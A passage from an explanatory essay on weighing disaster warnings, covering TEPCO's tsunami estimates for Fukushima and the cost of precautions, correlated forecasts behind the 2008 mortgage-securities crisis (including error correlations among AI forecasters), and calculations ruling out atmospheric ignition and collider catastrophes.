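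| Original design, from a tsunami that crossed the ocean from Chile in 1960 | 1966–72 | 3.1 m |
| Civil engineers' method | February 2002 | 5.4–5.7 m |
| TEPCO's calculation from a government assessment | 2008 | 8.4–10.2 m at the water intake, 15.7 m south of the reactor buildings |
| TEPCO's calculation from research on a tsunami in the year 869 | December 2008 | About 7.8–8.9 m at the intake |
| Civil engineers' method with new seabed data | February 2009 | 5.4–6.1 m |
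| The actual tsunami | March 2011 | About 13 m at the shore, 11.5–15.5 m around reactors 1 to 4 |

In the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method, engineers take the largest known earthquake for each stretch of sea and build a *source model* of it, a description of the fault's size, depth and movement from which a computer can calculate the wave. They check that the model reproduces the recorded heights, then vary the fault's position and angle and keep the highest result. On average, this gives twice the height of the largest recorded tsunami near the site, so TEPCO considered the method conservative. The company raised its pump motors by 20 centimetres to match the 2002 result, which left no room for error. According to court findings published by MEXT (2026), Japan's science ministry, the motors stood at 5.6 metres, level with the expected wave, and would fail within about a minute if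 the sea reached them.

In July 2002, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published a more worrying assessment. It concerned *tsunami earthquakes*, which happen close to an ocean trench and raise much larger waves than their shaking would suggest. The Headquarters said that one of about magnitude 8.2 could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, from Sanriku in the north to Boso near Tokyo. It estimated a 20% chance of one somewhere along the trench within 30 years, according to Japan's Association for the Study of Failure (失敗学会).

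The Headquarters supplied no source model for the trench off Fukushima, so in 2008 TEPCO's analysts took the model of the magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Sanriku in 1896 and moved it south. This produced the tsunami estimate of 15.7 metres.

### Why the standard method could not find the wave

The historical record includes three great tsunami earthquakes along the trench, in 1611 and 1896 off Sanriku and in 1677 off Boso, but none off Fukushima. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2011) says its method starts from the largest reliably recorded earthquake. Varying a known source can raise the estimated height of its wave, but it can't add a source where none is recorded. The highest result for Fukushima Daiichi came from a different kind of earthquake, nearer the coast.

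The same method was accurate at Onagawa, a nuclear plant further north. Its 2002 estimate there was 13.6 metres, because the record included large earthquakes off Sanriku, and the 2011 wave was 13 to 14 metres high. At Fukushima, the method did not cover the trench, so its low estimate was not evidence against the warning.

The gap in the record was still some evidence against the warning. Geologists' explanation was that the plates off Fukushima grip each other weakly and slip before much strain builds up. But the gap could also be due to chance. If three earthquakes fell at random among four equal stretches of trench, they would all miss any given stretch 42% of the time. If Fukushima's stretch could not produce such earthquakes, the gap was certain. The gap therefore favoured the geologists' explanation by about 2.4 to 1, which would lower someone's credence in the warning from 50% to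 30%.

TEPCO also took comfort from a 2006 report by the Central Disaster Prevention Council, the national disaster-planning body, because it left out the trench off Fukushima. But the Council considered only earthquakes that had happened before, so the omission followed from the gap in the record and added no new evidence about that gap.

### How the experts voted

Experts had already put numbers on the disagreement. In 2004, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers sent a questionnaire, *ロジックツリー重みづけ案 調査票*, to 36 people to set the weights in a logic tree it was building for tsunamis, and 35 replied. One question was whether great tsunami earthquakes happen only where history records them or anywhere along the trench.

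The plain average of the replies gave "anywhere" a weight of 40%, while the seismologists alone gave it 65%. The society counted each seismologist's answer four times and arrived at 50%. The weight therefore depended heavily on whose opinions counted, which is one reason the SSHAC process for American reactors does not treat weights as votes. Even the lowest figure was 40%, though, and all of them existed when TEPCO's managers met in 2008.

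A second poll came too late for that meeting. Minutes of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (2008) show members still discussing a draft that November. Its results, in the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *ロジックツリーの重みのアンケート結果(平成20年度)* (2014), split the "anywhere" view in two:

- Only where recorded: 40%.
- Anywhere, but with less movement of the fault in the south: 35%.
- Anywhere, with as much movement as in 1896: 25%.

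TEPCO's estimate of 15.7 metres assumed the last of these. The argument for less slip was that the southern trench lacks a wedge of soft sediment that may enlarge tsunamis further north. In the source models, the fault slipped 6.5 metres in 1677 and 9.7 metres in 1896. If the water height shrank in the same proportion, it would still be about 10.5 metres, just above the ground around reactors 1 to 4. That scaling is very rough, but it suggests that not all of the 35% was reassuring.

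### What the managers did

On 10 June 2008, TEPCO's civil engineers presented the new figure to Sakae Muto, the deputy chief nuclear officer, and Masao Yoshida, who managed the responsible department. The engineers had already consulted outside experts. One thought the company should allow for the earthquake because nobody could rule it out, and another called it a difficult question. Muto asked for more detail on the hazard and on ways to reduce it.

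The engineers returned on 31 July with the example of an offshore breakwater, which would cost several tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. It would lower the water at the seawater pumps by only a metre or two, but a longer one, combined with a wall several metres high, could protect the reactor buildings. The breakwater might also reflect waves towards neighbouring towns.

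Muto and Yoshida decided to refer the matter to the civil engineers' society and to act once it had set clear rules. Until then, the plant would keep using the standard method, which they believed was conservative. They also reasoned that nobody could work out the effect of the government's assessment without a source model for the area. This last argument was weak, because the lack of a model made the height of the wave uncertain but gave no reason to think it would be low.

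A member of the government's Headquarters told TEPCO that it could take precautions or ignore the assessment, but that it would need positive evidence to ignore it. This resembles the American rule for reactors, which requires the company to address any credible alternative model. The member also suggested looking for old tsunami deposits along the coast. TEPCO looked and found sand from the 869 tsunami at altitudes up to about 4 metres in the north of Fukushima Prefecture, but none in the south. It concluded that more research was necessary. Meanwhile, it had sent its formal request to the society in June 2009, nearly a year after the decision.

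### The earthquake that came

At 14:46 on 11 March 2011, an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The diesel generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, the largest wave came over the sea defences and left water 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around reactors 1 to 4. It flooded the electrical switchgear and disabled every generator except one at reactor 6. That generator also supplied reactor 5, and staff kept both reactors safe, partly because they were already shut down for inspection.

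The warning was based on a different earthquake from the one that occurred. TEPCO's analysts had assumed a single source of magnitude 8.3, but the actual rupture ran for about 500 kilometres through several regions at once and released about 11 times as much energy. Neither TEPCO nor the Headquarters had expected those regions to move together. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report (Interim Report)* stresses that the earthquake matched neither the government's assessment nor the models of the 869 tsunami.

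The seismologist Kunihiko Shimazaki, who had led the work on the 2002 assessment, argues in *予測されたにもかかわらず，被害想定から外された巨大津波* (2017) that the assessment was sound because the 2008 calculation almost matched the height of the real flood. The match was partly luck, because the real earthquake was much larger than the one assumed in the calculation. At the shore, the real wave was also about 3 metres higher than calculated. But the warning was partly right about the cause. Seismologists who studied the wave's shape attributed its slow initial rise to movement on the deeper plate boundary and its sudden peak to movement near the trench, where the assessment had placed the danger.

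A wall designed from the 2008 calculation might have been too low along the front of the site, but a generator on high ground would have stayed dry whichever earthquake caused the tsunami.

### Was the warning credible enough to act on?

Japanese courts have given conflicting answers. In 2017, Fukushima District Court ruled that the 2002 assessment should have led both the state and TEPCO to foresee a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres (The Japan Times, 2017). Tokyo District Court agreed in July 2022, in a suit by TEPCO shareholders against former executives. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the judges found the assessment scientifically reliable because the country's leading researchers had compiled it. They also held that operators must prevent even unlikely nuclear accidents, because one could ruin the country. They ordered four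 executives to pay the company about 13.3 trillion yen.

The executives argued that the assessment was unreliable and that nobody could have foreseen so large a wave. Tokyo High Court cancelled the award in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the court said TEPCO should have respected the assessment. But the court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that required immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal. In the separate criminal case, the Supreme Court had made the acquittals of Muto and another former executive final that March. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the Supreme Court upheld the lower courts' finding that the accident was unpredictable.

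In deciding whether the state was liable, courts have considered whether action by the state would have helped. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, and lower courts have followed that ruling. Osaka District Court also found the state not liable on 2 September 2026, citing a substantial possibility that the accident would have happened anyway, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). The precedent has also influenced settlements. In August 2026, 176 evacuees dropped their claims against the state and settled with TEPCO, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

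TEPCO keeps losing compensation cases. In October 2026, Tokyo District Court ordered it to pay 63 million yen to 212 residents, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026). We can learn little about the warning from these awards, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage whether or not it was at fault.

Outside investigators focused more on safety culture than on blame for one decision. A review by the International House of Japan (2026) cites a 2012 report in which INPO, an American nuclear industry body, said that a habit of questioning assumptions might have helped TEPCO deal with the tsunami. It also cites the US National Research Council, which named the lack of a strong safety culture as an important contributing factor.

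The company's defenders correctly point out that experts were divided and that the regulator also regarded the tsunami of 869 as a matter for research. That may be a good answer to a charge of criminal negligence, but it is a much weaker reason for doing nothing, because a precaution can be worth its cost even if the warning is probably wrong.

### How likely did the wave have to be?

Suppose a safety measure costs $C$, works for $T$ years, and has a chance $e$ of preventing a disaster that would cost $L$. Ignoring interest, the measure pays for itself if the yearly probability of the wave is above

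$$p^* = \frac{C}{e\,L\,T}$$

We set $L$ to the 22 trillion yen that the shareholders first claimed. Fortune (2022) breaks this down into 8 trillion for dismantling the plant, 6 trillion for decontamination and waste storage, and 8 trillion for compensation. We assume that the plant would have run for 20 more years from 2008, and that each measure had a 50% chance of preventing the disaster. The cost of the sea defences fits TEPCO's rough estimate, but the other costs and the building times for doors and generators are assumptions for illustration.

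| Measure | Cost (yen) | Time to build | Worth it if the yearly chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watertight doors | 5 billion | 1 year | 1 in 42,000 |
| Generators and switchgear on high ground | 10 billion | 2 years | 1 in 20,000 |
| Breakwater and sea wall | 50 billion | 4 years | 1 in 3,500 |

We can now turn these thresholds into model weights. A 20% chance of such an earthquake somewhere along the trench in 30 years is about 0.74% a year. If a quarter of these earthquakes struck off Fukushima, the plant would face a dangerous wave about once in 540 years. If we assume that this rate holds when the warning is right, and that the trench poses no danger when it is wrong, the yearly risk is the weight on the warning times 1 in 540, as in a linear pool.

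On these assumptions, the sea wall was worth building at any weight above 15%, the generators above 2.7% and the doors above 1.3%. The doors would have paid for themselves even if only one in 77 such warnings were right. The warning got 50% in the 2004 poll, and the strictest version in the later poll still got 25%.

The results for the cheap measures also hold under large errors. If the wave were ten times rarer, the doors would still be worth fitting for anyone who gave the warning a weight above 13%, and the generators for anyone who gave it a weight above 27%. The wall would not be worth building even for someone certain of the warning.

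Cheap protection also weakens the case for expensive protection. If the doors and generators were already in place and the three measures failed independently, the wall would prevent only a quarter as many disasters as it would on its own. The tsunami estimate would then need a weight of 61% to justify building it. A company that considers only the wall may therefore reject all protection because the wall is expensive.

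### What waiting costs

Studying the warning first could still have been sensible for the wall. Imagine a free study that takes $d$ years and settles whether the warning is right. If the warning is wrong, waiting saves the cost of the measure. If it is right, the plant goes without protection worth $B$ a year in the meantime. With a weight of $w$ on the warning, it is better to act at once if

$$w > \frac{C}{C + dB}$$

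Here $B$ is about 20 billion yen, half of 22 trillion divided by 540. For a three-year study, the rule is to build the wall at once if the weight is above 45%, move the generators at once if it is above 14%, and fit the doors at once if it is above 7.5%. At a weight of 25%, the best plan is to start on the doors and generators while the experts study the wall. At 50%, the figure from the only poll the managers had, they should have started on the wall at once too.

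The formula assumes that the study gives a clear answer on time. A slow or inconclusive study is worth less, and one that could not change anyone's plans is worth nothing as a guide to action. At a weight of 25%, each year without the doors added about 5 billion yen in expected losses, as much as the doors themselves cost.

TEPCO could move quickly once it accepted the danger. After the accident, its *List of countermeasures against Tsunami* allowed one to one and a half months for a temporary sea wall. By 15 April 2011, the company had rerouted the power supply for the reactors' water pumps away from the area that another tsunami might flood. Before the accident, it had gone more than two and a half years after the July 2008 meeting without protecting the plant against the higher wave. Kageyama reported in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Associated Press, 2012) that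 company officials and regulators met to discuss a worst-case tsunami four days before the real one arrived.

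## Mortgage securities before 2008: many forecasts with one shared assumption

In 2005, the banks, rating agencies and investors that dealt in risky American home loans mostly expected those loans to do well. By 2008, losses on them had set off the largest financial crisis in decades. The banks already had a detailed model of the failure. Their own analysts had estimated how much the loans would lose if house prices fell, and the estimates were nearly right. But they thought a national fall in prices was very unlikely. Most other forecasters agreed, generally based on the same few decades of rising prices.

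### How the losses spread

*Subprime* mortgages were loans to people with poor credit records. Suppose a couple borrow $190,000 to buy a $200,000 house, and then one of them loses a job. If the house is now worth $230,000, they can sell it and repay the loan, or refinance (replace the loan with a new one). If it is worth only $170,000, a sale would leave them in debt, and few lenders would refinance them. They stop paying, and the lender seizes the house and recovers perhaps half of the loan. So borrowers usually defaulted only when they had suffered a personal misfortune and also owed more than the house was worth. Although misfortunes strike households at different times, a national fall in house prices makes all of them more vulnerable to default at once.

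Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, found that 84% of the borrowers who lost their homes between 2007 and 2010 first fell behind when their monthly payment was still the same as at the start of the loan. Many people nevertheless blamed loans whose interest rates jumped after two years.

Banks pooled about 2,000 subprime loans at a time and sold rights to the borrowers' payments in slices called *tranches*. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and each tranche above it lost money only after the one below had lost everything. The top tranches, rated AAA, often had more than 20% of the pool beneath them. If lenders recovered half of each failed loan, 40% of the borrowers could lose their homes before the AAA investors lost any money.

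A *collateralised debt obligation*, or CDO, repeats this process with other debts instead of home loans. A typical mortgage CDO held 90 to 100 low-ranking tranches from different pools, most of them rated BBB, well below AAA. The bank divided the payments from these into new tranches, and the agencies rated the top ones AAA too.

The second AAA rating made sense only if the BBB tranches were unlikely to fail together. Suppose a CDO holds 100 of them, each has a 5% chance of losing everything, and the top tranche is safe unless more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than 20 fail is about 1 in 50 million. If they fail only when a national fall in house prices wipes out all 100 together, the chance is 5%. Reactor engineers call this a common-cause failure.

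Banks had kept many of the top CDO tranches. Gorton (2008) describes the result as essentially a banking panic, in which short-term lenders refused to fund banks because they reasonably feared losses on subprime loans.

### Right about the losses, wrong about prices

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated how much a typical pool of that year's subprime loans would lose under five scenarios for house prices, and assigned a probability to each.

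| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Rise 11% a year | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Rise 8% a year | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

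Weighting the losses by these probabilities gives an expected loss of 6.0%. House prices fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario. By 2008, market prices and forecasts implied losses of 17% to 22% on comparable pools, and a 2012 forecast put them at about 22%.

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) found similar accuracy in a model from JPMorgan, whose analysts had compared cities. In Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen only 6% since the loans began, 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88%, only 2% were. The analysts never extended their curves to a 20% fall in prices. Doing so would have predicted that 35% of borrowers would be behind by May 2008 and that losses would have reached 4%. The actual figures were 39% and 4.27%.

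The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2013), wondered how experts could get the hard question right, by predicting what falling prices would do to the loans, but get the easy question about prices wrong. The question about prices may not have been easier, because analysts could learn how borrowers respond to prices from thousands of loans in dozens of cities but had only one history of national prices.

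A 5% event happens one time in twenty, so the crash alone does not prove that the 5% from Lehman's analysts was too low, though it favours a forecast of 50% over theirs by 10 to 1. The rest of their table is stronger evidence, because it gives an 80% probability to prices rising by about 5% a year or more. American house prices rose by less than 1% a year after inflation from 1890 to 2004, so even with inflation at 3%, the base scenario assumed faster growth than the long-run average. Foote and his co-authors call the two scenarios above it almost euphoric. Still, academic economists disagreed at the time about whether prices were too high, and Gerardi and colleagues think an informed person could honestly have believed in early 2005 that prices would not fall much.

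### AAA on paper

An AAA rating is supposed to mean almost no risk of loss. The agency Standard & Poor's had a record that seemed to justify its ratings. Of the 6,137 mortgage securities it had rated AAA between 1978 and 2004, only 0.07% had defaulted.

The AAA tranches that depended directly on home loans held up fairly well. Investors lost money on fewer than 10% of those issued in 2006, even though 70% of the loans in some pools ended in foreclosure. That share is still far higher than 0.07%, though it includes losses short of default. Investors lost money on about 90% of the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs issued in the same year.

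Foote and his co-authors trace the difference to how the banks and agencies analysed the two products. Mortgage analysts modelled each borrower, so they could lower every house price by 10%, recalculate each borrower's equity, and see defaults rise together across the country, even though their data contained no such fall in prices. CDO analysts didn't model borrowers. They used past market data to estimate how often BBB tranches got into trouble at the same time, and found that this was rare because house prices had not fallen nationally during the period they studied.

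At the Swiss bank UBS, mortgage analysts published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches. Meanwhile, UBS was creating CDOs from such tranches and investing heavily in them. By June 2008, it had lost $38 billion on mortgages. The bank had both a detailed model of failure and a reassuring statistical record, but apparently nobody there compared them.

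Standard & Poor's took a severe fall in house prices seriously but underestimated the damage. In September 2005, it tested a scenario in which prices fell by 30% for half the loans in a pool and by 10% for the rest. It predicted a loss of 5.8% and no defaults or downgrades among tranches rated BBB or higher. Analysts at one bank replied that their own model gave more than twice that loss in the same scenario. The bank estimated the damage well, but it called a national fall in prices "remote". Both concluded that the securities were sound. Someone who counted only these conclusions would have found two reasons to think the securities were safe, even though combining the agency's scenario with the bank's loss model would have given cause for alarm.

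### What the optimists shared

Nearly all the forecasters used similar data. There had been almost no subprime loans before 1998, and the standard databases contained no sustained fall in house prices. Many of the repayments in these databases also depended on rising prices. A struggling borrower whose house had gained value might refinance three times before defaulting, and lenders would record three loans repaid and one failure. Forecasters could look at repayment records, past losses, the history of ratings and the price of default insurance, but rising house prices had improved all four, so they were not separate reasons for confidence.

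The forecasts also depended on one another. Analysts at one bank argued that national house prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972, and that regional falls had coincided with deep regional recessions. They expected no national fall because few economists were predicting a recession. Analysts at another bank objected that these prices were not adjusted for inflation, and that real prices had often fallen.

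Better evidence was available in Massachusetts property records, which covered a sharp fall in house prices in the early 1990s and followed each owner through every refinancing. Gerardi and colleagues used these records to test what an analyst could have predicted with data up to 2004 and perfect knowledge of later prices. A model fitted to 2000–04 accounted for about 85% of the foreclosures among people who bought in 2004 and 63% among those who bought in 2005. A version fitted to 1990–2004 accounted for only a third of the foreclosures in the 2005 group. Because the results were sensitive to the choice of years, an analyst who wanted a low estimate could have produced one.

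The banks earned fees from creating the securities and paid the agencies to rate them, so both had a reason to be optimistic. Foote and his co-authors doubt that these incentives explain much. The banks paid for ratings on both kinds of AAA security, yet only the CDO ratings failed almost completely. Insiders also lost the most money, and executives at Bear Stearns had put their own savings into funds that collapsed. These losses are good evidence against a plan to deceive investors, but weaker evidence against wishful thinking. Foote and his co-authors themselves suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had little reason to speak up. Löffler (2009) argues that the usual methods for modelling risk were adequate, but that risk managers failed to use them or were overruled by their bosses.

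Each of these causes produces correlated errors, so their exact mix matters little to someone deciding how much weight to give the optimists' agreement.

### How many forecasts are there really?

Suppose $n$ forecasters estimate the same quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many forecasts, have the same variance $\sigma^2$ (a measure of their typical size), and have the same correlation $r$ between every pair. The variance of the error in their average is then

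$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$$

If the errors were independent, $r$ would be zero and the average of $m$ forecasts would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of models*, the number of independent forecasts that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five forecasts whose errors have a correlation of $r = 0.8$ are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasts (5 / 4.2). Adding more forecasts with the same correlation hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is 1.25 here.

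| Correlation between errors | 5 forecasts are worth | 50 forecasts are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that when sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution, the upper limits on the precision and value of their information "tend to be remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, call it surprising how little another correlated expert usually adds.

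For the footbridge, treating the five optimistic framings as 1.2 views would raise the linear pool from 11.7% to about 28%. This is only a rule of thumb, because the formula is for errors in estimating a quantity, not for the chance that a model is right.

The formula has two serious limitations. It assumes that errors average out to zero, but if every forecaster wrongly assumes that prices can't fall, their errors all point the same way and averaging doesn't remove them. It also needs a value for $r$, and one measured in good times may be far too low in bad ones. The CDO analysts' estimates of correlation described the years they had studied reasonably well, but to estimate the correlation in bad times, they needed to ask what could make all the tranches fail together.

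High agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated, because perfect forecasters would also agree. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu model how correlations arise between experts who weigh the same pieces of information. In their model, experts agree more when they give similar importance to each piece and when the pieces are correlated, as the signs of health in the mortgage market were. They also discuss earlier work showing that adding an expert who differs from the group helps more than simply adding the one with the best record.

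Recent measurements on AI models show how strong the effect can be. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, which makes the three forecasters worth about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. These figures overstate how far the models share mistakes, because Spiro measured each error as the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If three forecasters all correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have the same error through bad luck. The models tested were also older ones, such as GPT-4o.

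Questions with definite answers avoid most of this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula they were worth 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Choosing better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

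### When agreement should make a forecast more extreme

Agreement based on separate evidence can justify a forecast more extreme than anyone's own, as with the two experts who each said 25%. Suppose three analysts all start from a 10% chance of a national fall in house prices. One compares prices with rents, another counts unsold homes, and a third asks buyers why they are buying. Each analyst then raises the chance to 25%, which triples the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. If the three pieces of evidence are really separate, the odds should triple three times, to 3:1, or a 75% chance. If all three analysts had instead read the same report about rents, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 25% would be right.

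Shared optimism is dangerous for the same reason. Suppose five banks each start with a 10% estimate of the chance that national house prices will fall, then lower it to 5% after looking at the record of past prices. Because they all used the same record, their combined estimate should still be 5%. Treating their estimates as five separate findings would mean multiplying the original odds by 0.47 five times, which gives a chance of about 1 in 380.

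For cases in between, the effective number gives a simple rule if everyone started from the same probability and moved by the same amount:

$$\text{combined log-odds} = \text{starting log-odds} + n_{\text{eff}} \times \text{one forecaster's shift}$$

The rule is exact if, given whether the event will happen, the forecasters' evidence is normally distributed, equally strong and equally correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the five banks' agreement lowers the chance only from 5% to 4.4%.

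Nobody knows the correlation exactly, but we can often ask where each forecast came from. If the five banks would all have changed their forecasts had the record included a national fall in house prices in 1991, their agreement is little more evidence than one bank's forecast alone.

### The pessimists could share errors too

The pessimists' forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, made $15 billion for his fund by betting against subprime securities. His case for a fall in house prices rested mainly on one chart, which showed that prices had risen 1.4% a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and over 7% a year for the next five years. Paulson concluded that prices would have to fall by almost 40% to return to their old trend, though those two growth rates alone imply a fall of only about 24%. If ten investors had become pessimistic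 because of this chart, their forecasts should have counted as roughly one.

The chart also didn't show when prices would fall. The same reasoning would have implied a fall of 15% in about 2003, after only three years of 7% growth, but prices kept rising until 2006. The chart didn't show that prices would fall in dollars either, because they could have returned to the trend by staying flat for years while other prices rose. People remember Paulson partly because he bet at the right time. An investor who made the same bet for the same reason three years earlier might have run out of money before prices fell.

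A forecaster who predicts a crash every year will eventually be right, but the prediction carries no information because it comes whether or not a crash is near. Suppose another forecaster gives a warning before 90% of crashes, but also in 45% of the periods when none follows. Each warning doubles the odds of a crash, which would raise a 5% chance to about 10%. To judge a warning, we need to know the forecaster's false alarms as well as the successes.

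Michael Burry, another investor who profited from the crash, used partly different evidence. He read the legal documents for dozens of loan pools and looked for the weakest pools. His agreement with Paulson was therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two people using the same chart, although both bets paid off because of the same fall in prices.

An investor had reason to avoid the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs even without trusting either of them. Lehman itself put a 5% chance on a fall in prices that would ruin the BBB tranches inside those CDOs. If that fall also wiped out the AAA tranches, a buyer would need extra interest worth about 5% of the investment to break even. A 5% risk is about 70 times the default rate Standard & Poor's had recorded for AAA mortgage securities, so even the optimists' probability was far too high for an AAA rating.

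## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: disaster scenarios tested by calculation

The warnings about the shuttle's seals, the Fukushima tsunami and mortgage securities all came true. Physicists have also had to judge warnings of a much worse disaster that has not happened, the end of life on Earth. In the 1940s, some of the people building the atomic bomb feared that it would set fire to the air. From 1999, critics of new particle colliders feared that the machines would create an object that consumed the planet. A record of past successes could not settle either question, because nobody had done the experiment before and nobody would survive to record a failure. Physicists therefore examined each proposed mechanism for a step that could not happen.

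### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei hit each other hard enough, they can react and release energy. A bomb might start these reactions in the air around it, which would heat the next layer of air, and so on around the world. But the reactions could spread only if they produced heat faster than the burning air lost it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller compared how fast nuclear reactions in air would produce heat with how fast radiation would carry it away in LA-602, a report they wrote for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. The heat from each reaction goes first to the nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons. Fast electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of it escapes because hot air is transparent to it. When they were unsure of a number, the physicists chose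 a value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that every direct hit between nitrogen nuclei caused a reaction. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that the losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains".

They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and they worried that it fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. To start a fire at that temperature, though, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius. A rough calculation puts the energy needed at 20,000 megatons, some 400 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded. A fire that grew to a few hundred metres would also lose heat faster, because the radiation would hit more hot electrons on its way out and carry off some of their energy.

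The report left open a "distant" possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way, and it called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite the planet. They found that the atmosphere could not burn in this way, and that the oceans could only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

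None of this work gives a probability. Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Hans Bethe, a central figure in the wartime calculations, told Kent through a colleague that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. An energy balance can show that a fire would go out, but to get a probability of disaster from it, someone must also judge how likely the calculation is to be wrong.

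### Collisions that nature has already made

A collider accelerates two beams of particles and smashes them together. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York State was built to collide gold nuclei, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, mainly collides protons. Critics worried especially about two things these collisions might produce.

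One was the *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet would attract nuclei and might absorb them until it had converted the whole Earth. Kent breaks this scenario into five steps: strange matter is stable, negatively charged lumps of it are stable, the collider makes one, the lump survives being slowed down, and it keeps absorbing nuclei without limit. Physicists generally find the arguments against the first three steps convincing, but if those steps were possible, the last two would be plausible.

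The other worry was a microscopic black hole. The LHC could make one only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity at very short distances. Almost all physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once, but if it didn't, it might sink into the Earth and grow.

The standard reply is that similar collisions have already happened in nature without disaster. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than a collider's beams. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report for CERN, estimates that about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's surface and 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than 3 × 10²² collisions. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ in each of its two largest detectors, so the equivalent of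 its whole programme has already occurred about 100,000 times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

### Why slow products matter

This reply has a gap. Colliders crash particles head-on, so some of what they produce may be almost at rest, just as the wreckage stays near the spot when two cars of equal weight and speed crash head-on. A cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever it produces flies on at close to the speed of light, much as the wreckage flies down the road when a speeding lorry hits a parked car.

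The difference in speed affects both scenarios. A fast strangelet would probably break up when it hit another nucleus, but a slow one might survive. A fast black hole with no electric charge would pass straight through the Earth. If only slow strangelets or trapped black holes are dangerous, the Earth would have survived its cosmic rays whether or not colliders are safe. Its survival is therefore no evidence about colliders, just as the survival of bridges on unsalted roads was no evidence about corrosion from salt.

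Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, considered a natural source of slow strangelets: occasional head-on collisions in space between cosmic rays of similar energy. Any slow strangelets produced this way would drift in the gas between the stars, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see too few supernovae for this to be common. From that, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 1 in 10¹⁹ per RHIC collision, or about 1 in 50 million over ten years of running. They called this bound "safe and stringent" and said RHIC could safely run for 500 million years.

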